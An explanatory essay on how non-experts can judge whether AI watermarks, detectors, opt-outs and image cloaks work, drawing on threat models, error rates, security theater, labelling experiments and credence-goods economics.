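# How non-experts can judge whether AI safety and protection tools work

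## What it means for a protection tool to work

A protection tool is a product, setting or technical measure offered as a way to reduce a stated harm from AI. The harm might be a student's chatbot-written essay, a faked recording of a politician, or an image generator that imitates an illustrator after training on her portfolio. Most people who rely on these tools cannot inspect how they work, so they have to go by what the maker tells them.

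Such tools come in four main kinds. Makers of AI systems place marks in what their systems produce. A watermark is a hidden pattern that a matching detector can find. Signed metadata is a cryptographically signed note, attached to a file, that records how the file was made. The usual standard for these notes is C2PA, also called Content Credentials. Google and OpenAI have both adopted SynthID, a watermark that lets people check whether a picture came from one of their models, as Simons (2026) reported in *Anthropic reveals how Claude secretly watermarks AI-written text*. Text is harder for the public to check. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, lets anyone look for a signed note in a file, but it offers text-watermark detection only to some businesses and to eligible organisations such as regulators, news media and researchers, according to its *How Claude marks AI-generated content*.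 The European Commission's Code of Practice for AI-generated content is voluntary, but the duties behind it, in Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, are law.

AI detectors estimate from the content alone whether AI made it, without needing a planted mark. Firms such as GPTZero and Pangram provide detectors for text, and others sell detectors for deepfakes, which are realistic fake or altered pictures, video and sound. Their customers include schools, publishers, marketers, and writers who want to know whether a detector would flag their own prose as AI-generated.

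Training opt-outs are signals, forms or settings that people use to ask AI companies not to train on their data or work. AI companies and online platforms offer them to account holders, and website owners can post a signal for the programs that collect web pages. An image cloak is a small alteration to a picture that is meant to stop AI models from learning from it or manipulating it. University research groups make most cloaking tools and give them away to artists and people who post photographs.

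A non-expert here is anyone who has to act on such a tool without being able to test it. This includes individual users, teachers and editors who judge other people's work, and officials who buy tools for institutions or write them into law. Their mistakes harm different people. An illustrator who trusts a useless cloaking tool harms only herself, but a teacher who trusts a bad detector may accuse an honest student, and an official who requires that detector by contract may cause false accusations in every school the contract covers. A software engineer can be a non-expert too, if the maker keeps the detector and its test results private.

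### Four gaps in "it works"

Imagine a product called EssayGuard with the advertisement "EssayGuard keeps AI out of your classroom with 99% accuracy." A head teacher can do very little with this claim because it leaves out which harm and which opponent EssayGuard protects against, how often it succeeds, and who did the measuring.

Whether a detector of AI-written essays works depends on what counts as AI-written. In *'Your AI Text is not Mine'*, Dycke, Sakharova and colleagues (2026) found five working definitions in the research on text detectors, many of them only partly stated, and added two of their own. Some researchers label a whole document as human or machine. Others label single sentences, or only those that break a particular policy on AI use. The same essay can therefore be acceptable under one definition and not under another. The team then had 99 people write more than 350 texts,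 partly with AI help, and logged every edit and every request to the AI. The detectors they tested on these texts often did well only under particular definitions. A school that allows AI to correct grammar but not to draft paragraphs could therefore buy a detector that does well under some definitions but not under the one that matches its policy.

Security specialists use the term "threat model" for a description of whom or what a protection should stop and what that opponent can do. *Your Security Plan*, a guide from the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, explains the idea with a house whose owner might worry about burglars, roommates or guests. A front-door lock helps against a burglar but not against a roommate with a key. For EssayGuard, the opponent might be a pupil who pastes in a chatbot's answer unchanged, or one who spends an evening rewording it.

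*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) advises researchers who build defences against adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make an AI system err. It argues that without a stated threat model, a claim of protection is usually either impossible to refute or trivially easy to refute. If the maker never named an opponent, the maker can dismiss any defeat by saying the tool was never meant to stop that attacker. If the claim covers every opponent, a single expert with unlimited time will refute it. The paper also asks attackers to judge claims fairly. An attack from outside the stated threat model may show that a tool is of little practical use, but it does not show that the maker's claim was false.

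Measuring how often a tool goes wrong takes at least two numbers, because it can go wrong in two ways. The false positive rate is the share of innocent cases that the tool wrongly flags. For a smoke alarm, this is the share of evenings without a fire on which it goes off anyway. The false negative rate is the share of real cases that the tool misses, such as the share of fires that don't set off the alarm. A third number, the base rate, is how common the thing the tool looks for is among the cases being checked, and it doesn't depend on the tool. EFF's guide illustrates this with building collapses, which are far more likely in San Francisco, where earthquakes are common, than in Stockholm. Likewise, a flag from EssayGuard is less likely to be right in a class where one pupil in fifty cheats than in a class where half do.

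Error rates also vary with the kind of writing being tested. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) reports that detectors set to flag 1 percent of the human writing in a standard test collection had higher false positive rates on control pages from the web. The method somewhat overstates those rates because it counts any AI text among the control pages as a false alarm, but the increase is still a warning that a rate measured on one kind of writing may not apply to another. False negative rates also depend on which AI system produced the text.

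*AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested GPTZero and Pangram on application essays from before the release of ChatGPT, which people had almost certainly written themselves. Both products labelled very few of them "AI". But when the researchers also counted GPTZero's "mixed" verdicts and accepted less confident ones, its false positive rate rose roughly tenfold. They could not estimate false negatives, because nobody knew which of the later applicants had used AI. This problem is common, because old human writing is easy to find, whereas people who secretly used a chatbot rarely admit it.

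It also matters who does the measuring. A test is independent when somebody with no stake in the result designs, runs and publishes it. Even careful tests may not be published in full. In *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested 22 commercial deepfake-detection models on material that the vendors had not seen, but their contracts with the vendors required them to hide which product earned which score. A buyer can therefore learn how well the best product did, but not which product it was.

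With the gaps filled, the EssayGuard advertisement might read as follows, again with invented figures:

> In March a university group that takes no money from EssayGuard's maker tested it on 2,000 English essays. Pupils aged 14 to 18 wrote 1,000 of them under supervision, and three named chatbots wrote the other 1,000 from start to finish. EssayGuard wrongly flagged 10 of the pupils' essays (1 percent) and missed 150 of the chatbots' essays (15 percent). After pupils spent ten minutes rewording each chatbot essay, EssayGuard missed 450 (45 percent). The group has published the essays and the scores.

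This version would sell less well, but it is a much better claim because every sentence in it could turn out to be false. A marketer could still get "99%" out of it by quoting only the share of pupils' own essays that EssayGuard cleared. Specialists can state such a claim in one sentence. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), a study of failed defences for image-recognition systems, gives as an example of a good claim 90 percent accuracy against an attacker who knows everything about the system and may change each pixel by no more than 0.031. On the usual scale from 0 to 1, that is about 3 percent of the range from black to white.

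### In the laboratory, in ordinary use, and against an opponent

Even a well-formed claim about a tool holds only for the conditions in which the tool was tested. People often confuse three questions: whether the tool works as its maker claims in a laboratory, whether it does so in ordinary use, and whether it does so when someone is trying to defeat it.

Medicine has long kept the laboratory and ordinary use apart. Haynes (1999), in *Can it work?*, credits the British epidemiologist Archie Cochrane with the distinction between efficacy, the good a treatment does under ideal circumstances, and effectiveness, the good it does under the usual ones. For protection tools, effectiveness is how far a protection reduces the harm in ordinary use. The effectiveness of an umbrella is how much drier its owner stays over a year, counting the days when it was at home in the cupboard. By the same standard,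 an opt-out setting that few people can find has low effectiveness even if the company honours every request. (The EU's Code of Practice uses the word in another sense, for whether people can get at a detection result and understand it.)

A tool can pass in the laboratory and fail outside it, as the US Federal Trade Commission documented in the case of an AI detector. According to the FTC's August 2025 complaint, *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, the company Workado advertised its detector as 98.3 percent accurate. The underlying model came from an undergraduate thesis by students in Norway, who had put it online for anyone to use. They trained it on abstracts of research papers, half written by people and half by ChatGPT, and it scored 98.3 percent on academic text. Workado's customers mostly wanted to check marketing copy and other everyday prose, some of it from chatbots that weren't used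 in the training. The students had also tested the model on non-academic text and publicly posted the results. Their best accuracy there was 74.5 percent, and the model caught only 53.2 percent of the AI-written passages. The FTC announced that Workado settled and that the final order bars it from making claims about a detector's effectiveness without competent and reliable evidence.

The FTC's press release on the settlement misdescribed a figure from the agency's own complaint. It gave the detector's accuracy on general-purpose content as 53 percent, attributed the figure to independent testing, and compared the product to a coin toss. In the complaint, 53.2 percent is the share of AI text that the model caught, as measured by the model's own developers. A coin toss would also flag half of all human writing, and the 53.2 percent figure doesn't measure how often the detector does that. The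 correction doesn't make Workado's claim look any better, but the mistake shows how easily a single error rate can be taken for overall accuracy, even by people whose job is to check such claims.

Deepfake detectors show the same fall on a larger scale. Many have an AUC close to 1 on the academic collections that researchers used to test them, where 1 means perfect separation of real from fake and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Chandra and colleagues ran openly available detectors on videos, recordings and pictures that people had flagged as suspicious during 2024. The average AUC fell by 50 percent for video, 48 percent for audio and 45 percent for images, and the best of these detectors reached 0.58. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026), which surveys such tests, reports that commercial products did better, though none reached 90 percent accuracy. Trained human labellers disagreed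 with one another on fewer than 10 percent of items, so 90 percent was a reasonable target. The commercial products were the versions of December 2024, and the collection is probably harder than everyday material, since people tended to submit what they could not judge for themselves. But those are the cases for which people want a detector.

Robustness is how well a protection holds up when content changes or when someone tries to defeat it. Everyday changes can weaken a protection even when nobody is trying to defeat it. In *Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild*, Pirogov and Artemev (2025) built a set of more than 500,000 deepfake images and found that ordinary JPEG compression, which shrinks a picture file, or a simple image enhancement could sharply reduce a detector's performance.

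When someone is trying to make a tool fail, ordinary testing stops being a good guide. Carlini and colleagues point out that a system that fails once in a billion tries will get through a million random trials without a failure more than 99.9 percent of the time, so this test can rarely tell it apart from a system that never fails. But an attacker searches for the inputs that cause failure instead of trying inputs at random. The researchers therefore consider tests against old, off-the-shelf attacks of very limited use, and want the tester to study the particular defence and design an attack to fit it. They also want the tester to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, apart from small secrets that the defender can easily replace, such as a cryptographic key. A non-expert can ask, without any mathematics, whether anyone competent who knew how the tool worked has tried to break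 it, and what happened.

A tool can do badly on that question and still be worth having if the threat model is modest. In *Beyond Watermarks*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, Kevin Klyman and Renée DiResta point out that changing one line of code removes the watermark from Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator whose code is public. They expect watermarks to be only a minimal deterrent to sophisticated adversaries such as state propagandists, but they think watermarking is still worth pursuing because it adds friction for the average user and so probably reduces the volume of manipulative content. An official who wants fewer casual fakes can therefore reasonably ask for watermarks, but the claim that "watermarks work" would mislead an official trying to stop a foreign propaganda unit, who needs something else.

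## Security theater and the feeling of being protected

Protection tools affect both how much harm people suffer and how safe they feel, but the two don't always change together. In *The Psychology of Security (Part 1)*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2008) distinguishes the reality of security from the feeling of it. The reality depends on how likely various harms are and how well countermeasures reduce them. Given enough crime statistics, anyone can calculate how much safer a burglar alarm makes a house, as insurers routinely do. The feeling depends on how people react to risks and countermeasures, so neighbours in identical houses may feel very differently about their safety.

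Being protected and feeling protected can combine in four ways. Someone with a working burglar alarm may feel safe or may lie awake worrying. Someone with a broken alarm may sleep soundly because they haven't noticed, or may know it is broken and worry. The person who worries despite a working alarm and the person who hasn't noticed a broken one have both misjudged their safety. Reassurance would help the first, but the second needs the alarm fixed.

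People make both mistakes with AI. A teacher who relies on a detector that misses half of all chatbot essays is too trusting, while a newspaper reader who takes a genuine photograph for a fake is too suspicious. The second mistake seems to be common. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 British adults the same article with either a news agency's photograph or a matching AI image. Many people thought even the real photograph was AI-generated, and that belief cut demand for the outlet's newsletter by about 10 percentage points.

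Schneier writes that people weighing up a security measure may misjudge how severe or probable the harm is, what the measure costs, or how well it works. Someone who overrates a measure will use it when they shouldn't. In *Beyond Fear*, he also noted that people exaggerate risks that are spectacular or widely discussed. Deepfakes fit that description, so demand for protection against them can easily grow faster than the evidence about which protections work.

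Schneier uses the term "security theater" for measures that provide the feeling of security without the reality. He has defined it in two ways that don't quite match. *In Praise of Security Theater* (Schneier, 2007) defines it by purpose, as security "primarily designed to make you feel more secure". In a passage that Mother Jones (2009) quoted, he defined it by result, as measures that reassure people "without doing anything to actually improve their security". His example there was an office lobby guard who checks that every visitor has a photo ID, although nobody has explained how that protects anyone.

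### When reassurance does good

Schneier's 2007 essay starts with a visit to friends who had just had a baby. Every newborn at the hospital wore a radio ankle tag that would set off an alarm if the baby left the maternity ward. The United States had had about 233 infant abductions over the previous 22 years, with about 4 million births a year, so the risk was roughly 1 in 375,000, compared with an infant mortality rate of 1 in 145. Abductions had also become much rarer, which Schneier credited mostly to hospital education programmes.

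He concluded that the bracelets were there mainly to reassure mothers, and that this was a good reason to have them. Doctors kept taking babies away for tests, which frightened mothers far more than the danger warranted, and a cheap bracelet made their fear more proportionate. He said much the same about tamper-resistant packaging for medicines, which appeared in the 1980s after well-publicised poisonings. A poisoner with a syringe can get through the seal, but the risk was already minimal, and the packaging helped people see it that way.

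This defence works only where people are more frightened than they should be. If the danger is real, a measure that calms people also removes their reason to act. Schneier thinks politicians and companies usually use theater this way, and that it is a bad trade-off most of the time.

Security theater may also protect someone other than the person it reassures. Schneier points out that a hospital without bracelets could face a weeping mother in front of a jury, so the bracelets gave the hospital real protection against lawsuits. Likewise, a school might buy EssayGuard, the imaginary essay detector, because parents keep asking what it is doing about chatbots. The purchase would protect the school from complaints even if EssayGuard never caught a cheat, but it would harm any honest pupil the tool wrongly flagged.

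### Sincere makers, weak locks and the Sora logo

Schneier's two definitions of security theater, one based on purpose and the other on effect, classify a useless product differently if its maker believes it works. Workado, for instance, advertised an accuracy figure for its AI detector that came from a real test, but only on academic text. If its managers believed the figure, the detector wasn't theater by purpose. But customers who relied on it were no better protected than if the managers had lied.

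For a buyer, it is more useful to define security theater by its effect than by its maker's intent, because a buyer can sometimes find out what a measure does but rarely what its maker was thinking. By that definition, security theater is any measure that makes people feel safer but does little or nothing to protect them. What the maker knew still matters in deciding how much to blame them.

The same protection can be sensible against one threat and theater against another. A cheap padlock on a garden shed will deter a teenager trying door handles, but a thief with bolt cutters will get through it in seconds. If the owner keeps a rake in the shed and knows that the lock stops only opportunists, she has an accurate idea of her security. If she moves her jewellery into the shed because it has a lock, the lock is theater, because she now has to worry about thieves with bolt cutters.

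The visible logo on AI video is a lot like the padlock. OpenAI released Sora 2, a video generator, on 30 September 2025, and put a small cartoon cloud with eyes on every video it made. The technology news site 404 Media tried three websites that offered to remove the logo, and each did so within seconds (*Sora 2 Watermark Removers Flood the Web*, October 2025). OpenAI had also embedded signed metadata, but Rachel Tobac, who runs the firm SocialProof Security, said that removal tools could easily defeat that too. She showed 404 Media several convincing unmarked clips, including one of a child pleading with their parents for bail money.

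The logo does nothing against a scammer who makes a clip like that, and it is theater for anyone who relies on it to expose the scam. But most people who make a silly video and post it straight from the app have no reason to remove the logo, and it correctly identifies their videos as AI-generated. It isn't known how many Sora videos circulated with the logo and how many without. 404 Media showed that the logo was easy to remove, but not that removal was common. One posting of an unmarked clip, in which a woman on the subway proposes to a stranger, got almost 5 million likes on TikTok, and many commenters believed it was real. Nobody knows whether they would have been more suspicious if OpenAI had never used a logo.

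### Is a weak protection worse than none?

Some critics of weak protections think that people would be better off without them. Their argument has three premises:

1. Users believe that the protection works.
2. Because they believe this, they take risks that they would otherwise avoid.
3. The harm from those extra risks is greater than the harm that the protection prevents.

The third premise is easier to satisfy when the tool is weak. Suppose an image cloak prevents 10 percent of the harm that comes from each picture a photographer posts. If she trusts it and posts 20 percent more pictures, she ends up with 1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08 times the original harm, so the cloak leaves her worse off. If it prevents 90 percent of the harm, she would have to post more than ten times as many pictures before she was worse off. In general, a tool that prevents a share *e* of the harm does more harm than good once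 the user's exposure grows by a fraction greater than *e*/(1 − *e*).

The second premise describes risk compensation, also known as the Peltzman effect. The classic example is the seat belt. *Misplaced Confidences*, by Brandimarte, Acquisti and Loewenstein, summarises research finding that seat belts save lives, but fewer than their engineering would predict, because people who wear them tend to drive more recklessly, and that the belts seem to have increased deaths among pedestrians and cyclists. Risk compensation can therefore reduce a protection's benefit without eliminating it, and some of the harm can fall on people who never had the protection.

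Brandimarte and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in privacy. In their first experiment, 132 students answered questions, some of them intrusive, for profiles on a new campus networking site. One group learned that the site would definitely publish their profiles, and the other that it would publish a randomly chosen half. The second group ran half the risk, yet they answered only 61.5 percent of the intrusive questions, compared with 80.8 percent in the first group. The researchers think the random selection took away the students' feeling of control. The second group might instead have seen less point in writing answers that nobody would read, but then they should have put less effort into the open-ended questions, and they wrote about as much as the first group.

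In the third experiment, 134 students answered questions about things like stealing, lying and drug use. Some gave permission to publish simply by answering, while others had to tick a box. The students who had the box felt less worried about privacy and let the researchers publish more. Everyone who had a single box for all their answers ticked it. The researchers also asked some of these students for permission to publish their gender, age and country of birth, which make a person much easier to identify, and all of them agreed.

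These results support the second premise, at least for students filling in surveys. They don't bear on the third, because the experiments measured disclosure, not harm. Brandimarte and colleagues acknowledge that there was no objective standard for how much the students should have revealed.

### What the label experiments found

Warning labels allow a better test of the whole argument, because researchers can measure both the false beliefs a label prevents and any it creates. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020), in *The Implied Truth Effect*, showed 5,271 Americans a mix of true and false news headlines. For some participants, half the false headlines carried a tag saying that fact-checkers disputed them. People who saw no tags rated the false headlines 0.220 for accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1. Those who saw tags rated the tagged headlines lower, at 0.187, and the untagged false headlines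 slightly higher, at 0.229.

This small rise is the implied truth effect, and even a sensible reader can show it. Imagine a reader who thinks that 50 of 100 headlines are false and that fact-checkers tag half of the false ones. That leaves 75 untagged headlines, of which 50 are true, so she should give an untagged headline a two-thirds chance of being true. If fact-checkers tag only 5 of the 50, the right figure is 50 out of 95, or about 53 percent. Her mistake is to overestimate how much the fact-checkers have covered. Of the participants who were asked what a missing tag meant, 21.5 percent said that the headline had passed a check, so the first premise is true of some users, though far from all.

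A second experiment, with 1,568 people, put a red "FALSE" stamp on three-quarters of the false headlines and asked people whether they would share them. Without any stamps, people said they would share 29.8 percent of the false headlines. With stamps, they said they would share 16.1 percent of the stamped ones and 36.2 percent of the unstamped ones. Because the stamps covered so many headlines, they reduced the sharing of false headlines overall. If both effects stayed the same size, stamps would increase that sharing once fact-checkers caught fewer than about a third of the false headlines. The effects would probably change, since a missing stamp means less when stamps are rare, but that only helps if readers know how rare they are.

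Unlike a fact-checker's tag, an AI label describes only how a picture was made, and a real photograph can accompany a false claim. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) showed 24 social media posts to 1,354 people in the US and the EU. The posts paired true and false claims with real and AI-made images. Labels helped a little with false claims that came with AI images, which people judged correctly 84.9 percent of the time with a label and 82.1 percent without one. But people who saw labels were also more likely to believe false claims that came with real photographs, and less likely to believe true claims that came with labelled AI images. On a standard measure of how well people tell true claims from false ones, where zero means guessing, people who saw labels scored 0.41 and those who didn't scored 0.47.

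In this experiment, labels made people slightly worse at the task overall, which is about as close as the evidence comes to confirming the argument. The difference is small and only just statistically significant. People were also using the labels against a threat they were never meant to address. Even a perfect labelling system would leave real photographs unlabelled, so this is not a case of a protection that failed. The researchers think participants may have assumed that the platform had labelled everything false. Participants also kept relying on the labels in a version of the experiment where a third of the posts were mislabelled, and 75.7 percent of those who had seen labels wanted them on real platforms.

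Other experiments find smaller side effects or none. Höltervennhoff and colleagues note that earlier work on text headlines found no spillover onto unlabelled items. In *Implied Authenticity Effect*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan asked 877 German Instagram users whether the events in 12 posts had really happened. Half of the images were AI-made, and in the groups that saw labels, half of those AI images had one. Labelling an AI image lowered its perceived authenticity by about 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, and raised that of unlabelled images by about 0.02. The rise was clear only for genuine photographs; for unlabelled AI images it was about 0.01, which could be due to chance. If only genuine photographs gained, the labels were reassuring people who had been too suspicious, much as the bracelets reassured mothers. The experiment was too small to be sure of this. *The Unintended Consequences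 of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two larger experiments, with 11,044 people in all, and also found that partial labelling made unlabelled content seem more authentic.

Labels may also prevent less harm than these ratings suggest, because people can doubt a source and still be persuaded by it. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) tested AI-written messages about public policy on 1,601 Americans. The messages were about as persuasive when labeled as AI-written as when labeled as human-written or not labeled at all. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) found that explicit warnings about AI that flatters its users made people trust it less and think it less objective, but had only a limited effect on how far they followed its advice. A company that judged such a warning by asking users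 how much they trusted the AI would overestimate how well the warning protected them.

Together, the experiments show that weak protections have the kind of side effects the argument predicts, but not that these usually outweigh the benefits. Where researchers measured both, the balance depended mostly on how much of the bad material the labels covered and what people thought a missing label meant.

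### The case for partial protections

Most people who misuse AI aren't determined adversaries. Tobac and Hany Farid, a specialist in manipulated images at the University of California, Berkeley, both told 404 Media that easy removal was no reason to stop using watermarks. Tobac expected signed metadata to keep working against people who churn out AI videos with little persistence, but not against dedicated people. Klyman and DiResta made the same friction argument for image watermarks, and it doesn't depend on the protection being strong. Removing a logo takes only seconds, but someone has to think of doing it, find a website, and repeat the process for every clip. Artists and researchers similarly disagree about whether Glaze, an image cloak, is a useful deterrent even if experts can get around it.

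Even a label that is easy to remove can help enforce a law. China has required visible and hidden labels on AI content since September 2025, and Pawelczyk and colleagues report that the penalties cover removing labels as well as putting them on human-made content. A missing label can therefore be evidence that somebody broke the law, much as a cut padlock can be evidence of a break-in.

Labelling can also give honest creators a reason not to disclose that they used AI. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), a study of how social media platforms label AI content under EU law, cites research in which people engaged less with posts that carried an AI label. If creators stop disclosing, the remaining labels will cover less AI content and become more misleading. Farid objects that somebody will sooner or later release a video generator with no safeguards, whatever OpenAI does. This limits what any one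 company's mark can achieve, but the mark still has some value on the videos that carry it.

Labeling true content as well as false content can partly reduce these side effects. In the second experiment by Pennycook and colleagues, some participants saw "TRUE" stamps on three-quarters of the true headlines as well as "FALSE" stamps on false ones. This removed the implied truth effect and even slightly reversed it, because people could now tell that nobody had checked the unstamped headlines. The warnings on false headlines worked as well as before. YouTube similarly tells viewers that a camera captured a video when signed metadata confirms it.

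Explaining the policy wasn't enough. The participants who saw only "FALSE" stamps had read that a headline without one might be unchecked or might be true, but they still shared more of the unstamped false headlines.

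## Why users often cannot tell whether a protection works

People who rely on a protection tool often cannot check whether it worked. An illustrator who cloaks her pictures before posting them sees the same thing afterwards whether the cloak stopped an image generator from learning her style or did nothing. A teacher who runs essays through a detector gets a score for each one, but the pupils who fooled it don't come forward.

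### Clothes, wine and car repairs

Economists sort products by when the buyer can judge them. Clothes are a search good because a shopper can try on a coat before paying. Wine is an experience good because the buyer has to open the bottle to judge it. Dulleck and Kerschbamer use these examples in *The Economics of Credence Goods* to illustrate a distinction that Phillip Nelson drew in 1970. Darby and Karni added the credence good, which the buyer cannot judge even after using it, in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973). They meant qualities that are expensive to judge after purchase, so a buyer willing to pay for a check may still find out.

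The standard example is car repair. A driver can tell that his car runs again, but not whether it needed the new part he paid for. A common piece of advice, mentioned in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006), is to ask the mechanic to put the old part in the boot. This proves that the mechanic replaced something, and it gives the driver a chance to see whether the old part was broken. Sellers do seem to take advantage of customers who know less. In a Swiss study cited in the same paper, the average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. Doctors may also be healthier than their patients, which could explain some of the difference. *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods* (Chiu and Karni, 2020) describes a taxi experiment in Athens where health was not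 a factor. Drivers took passengers who seemed not to know the best route on significantly longer detours.

The buyer of a protection tool can know even less than the driver. Dulleck and Kerschbamer list conditions under which competition keeps expert sellers honest. One is that either the customer can verify what he received or the law makes the seller liable for an inadequate repair. In Chiu and Karni's model of two competing repair shops, some fraud always persists, even though customers refuse to pay unless the fault is gone. In both models, customers can see whether the problem is still there. The illustrator can't, so she can't withhold payment or sue over a failure she never learns about.

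Some security products are much easier to judge than others. A spam filter is close to an experience good, one that buyers can judge by using it, because the junk it misses lands in the inbox and the genuine messages it wrongly blocks sit in a folder where the user can find them. *The Market for Silver Bullets* (Grigg, 2008) gives the burglar alarm as a harder case. The owner can set it and hear it beep, but this shows only that the beeper works. To find out whether the alarm keeps burglars away, she would have to hire a burglar who was competent, typical and honest about the result, and another burglar might still use a different method.

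### How bad tools can drive out good ones

When buyers can't judge quality, the harm extends beyond the people who end up with a bad product. Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, showed this with used cars, where "lemons" are the bad ones. The computer scientist Ross Anderson gives a simple version in *Why Information Security is Hard*. A town has 100 good used cars for sale, each worth $3,000, and 100 lemons, each worth $1,000. Only the sellers know which are which. Since a buyer is equally likely to get either kind, he will pay about $2,000. Nobody wants to sell a $3,000 car for that, so only lemons are offered. Once buyers notice, the price drops to $1,000 and no good cars are sold.

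With many grades of quality, the market can disappear altogether. In Akerlof's example, put into dollars, cars are worth between nothing and $2,000 to their owners, spread evenly over that range, and each is worth 50% more to a buyer, so every car ought to be sold. But suppose the going price is $1,000. Owners will offer only the cars that are worth $1,000 or less to them. Those cars are worth $500 on average to their owners and $750 to buyers, so buyers won't pay $1,000. The same happens at any price *p*, because the average car on offer is worth *p*/2 to its owner and only 3*p*/4 to a buyer, so no cars are sold.

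Similar arithmetic applies to a tool that a firm must build before selling. For example, schools might be willing to pay $20 per pupil for an AI detector that works and $4 for one that mostly doesn't. The good detector might cost its maker $15 per pupil, including a share of the research, and the bad one $2. If schools believe that half the products are good but can't tell which, they will pay up to $12. The makers of good detectors would lose money at that price, so they leave the market, and schools then pay no more than $4. Together, the schools and the makers of good detectors lose the $5 per pupil they would have gained by trading.

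Makers of good detectors could stay in business if schools believed that at least 69 percent of products were good, because the price could then reach $15. But that market would be unstable. If 80 percent were good, schools would pay up to $16.80, and the profit per pupil would be $1.80 on a good detector and $14.80 on a bad one. Every maker of a good detector would be tempted to cut its research budget, and customers would not notice if it did.

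Akerlof argued that the cost of dishonesty includes the honest business it drives out as well as the money buyers lose to cheats. Anderson used Akerlof's model to explain why bad security products tend to drive out good ones even where many vendors compete. TaoSecurity's *Excerpts from Ross Anderson / Tyler Moore Paper* (2007) reproduces a passage in which he and Moore say that users who can't tell good antivirus software from bad might as well buy a program for $10 as a better one for $20.

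Anderson thinks the problem gets worse when the people who choose a product aren't the ones who suffer if it fails. Managers often knowingly buy second-rate products from big-name suppliers, because this makes them less likely to be fired if things go wrong. A school that buys EssayGuard because parents keep asking about chatbots is in much the same position.

Unlike Anderson, Grigg argues that sellers of security are often as ignorant as their customers, whereas the lemons model assumes that sellers know what they are selling. In his view, both sides copy what everybody else does and call it best practice. He admits that his evidence is anecdotal, and he probably goes too far, because a firm that makes a detector can at least run it on a thousand texts whose origin it knows. But his argument fits a company like Workado, which advertised an accuracy figure that came from someone else's test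 on a different kind of writing. Grigg's account is in one way more worrying than Akerlof's, because sellers who don't know which products are good can't be made to disclose it until somebody has tested the products.

Akerlof explained that used cars still sell because institutions such as guarantees, brand names and licences counteract uncertainty about quality. These work less well for a credence good. A guarantee pays out only if the owner notices the fault. Firms with brand names have a reason to maintain quality because disappointed customers stop buying, but customers of a useless cloak may never learn that it doesn't work. Outside evaluation is the usual alternative, but Anderson complained that under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying security products, the vendor paid for the evaluation and could shop around for the most lenient laboratory.

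### Claims that no evidence can refute

A good mechanic could find out what Akerlof's buyers don't know about a car, but Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research thinks that nobody can check some claims about security. In *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, Herley (2016) argues that a break-in shows that a system is insecure, whereas no observation can show that it is secure, because security depends partly on what happens later. Herley had used a six-character, lowercase password at a major online shop for fifteen years without incident. This doesn't prove that the password is secure, since a thief could guess it tomorrow.

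Claims of the form "you are not secure unless you do X" are unfalsifiable, which means that no possible observation could show them to be false. For example, to refute the claim that a password needs at least eight characters to be secure, somebody would have to produce a shorter password that is secure. Herley's has survived for fifteen years, but survival doesn't prove security, so neither it nor any other short password can be a counterexample. Likewise, if a company tells illustrators that they must cloak their pictures to be safe from imitation, illustrators who never did so and haven't been imitated don't prove the company wrong, because somebody still might imitate them.

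A more modest claim is that a measure improves security. Researchers can compare people who use the measure with people who don't, and if the users fare better, the claim has support. If both groups fare the same, a defender of the measure can reply that attackers may not have found the weakness yet, that they may be using an easier route for now, or that the attack may be too rare to show up in a study of that size. Herley accepts that such replies can be reasonable. Passengers on a ship with lifeboats, for example, have the same experience as passengers on a ship without them unless the ship sinks. But if a defender can always make these replies, no result can disprove the claim.

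One option is to define security as something measurable, such as the number of guesses a password can withstand. A longer password is then more secure by definition, but this doesn't show that anyone will try to guess the password or that people with longer passwords lose less money.

A new attack, or even a plausible story about one, is therefore a reason to adopt another precaution, but no evidence can justify dropping one, not even a year without trouble. Herley cites a calculation for somebody with 100 accounts who follows the advice to use a different random password for each, with every password about as hard to guess as eight random letters and digits. Remembering the passwords and which account each belongs to would be like memorising pi to 1,362 places. Each password is a sensible way to protect its own account, but remembering all 100 is impossible. Nobody has a good way to decide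 which precautions to skip, either. In a survey that Herley cites, 231 computer security experts disagreed widely about which advice to ordinary users mattered most.

Herley and van Oorschot's *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit* describes how password rules went largely untested for three decades. In 1978 two researchers recommended capital letters, digits and special characters, assuming that people would then choose random-looking strings. They also recommended storing passwords only in scrambled form, which was good advice but made it hard for anyone to see what people were choosing. Meanwhile, organisations put great effort into making users comply with the rules. When researchers finally got hold of data, they found that the rules were not having the predicted effect. In another experiment, which tested the rule that people should change their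 passwords regularly, many of the new passwords were easy to guess from the old ones.

Vague wording can make a claim as hard to refute as a reference to the future can. Herley and van Oorschot use the old example that no true Scotsman puts sugar in his porridge, which nobody can refute because the speaker decides who counts as a true Scotsman. A maker's claim that its detector "catches AI writing unless it has been substantially edited" is just as hard to refute, because the maker decides what counts as substantial.

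The history of passwords shows that Herley's conclusion is too strong if it means that people never abandon a bad measure. People abandoned some password rules, or at least stopped believing in them, after somebody tested a specific assumption behind them. Herley's argument leaves room for this, because he holds that a claim becomes refutable once it states the conditions under which the measure should make a visible difference. For example, lifeboats make no difference on a calm crossing, but they should make a large difference to passengers whose ship has sunk, and if they don't, they are useless. The conditions have to be definite. "Given a sufficiently motivated attacker" is too vague, because anyone can say that the attacker in a particular case wasn't motivated enough. A time limit helps, since "somebody will guess this password within a year" can turn out to be false.

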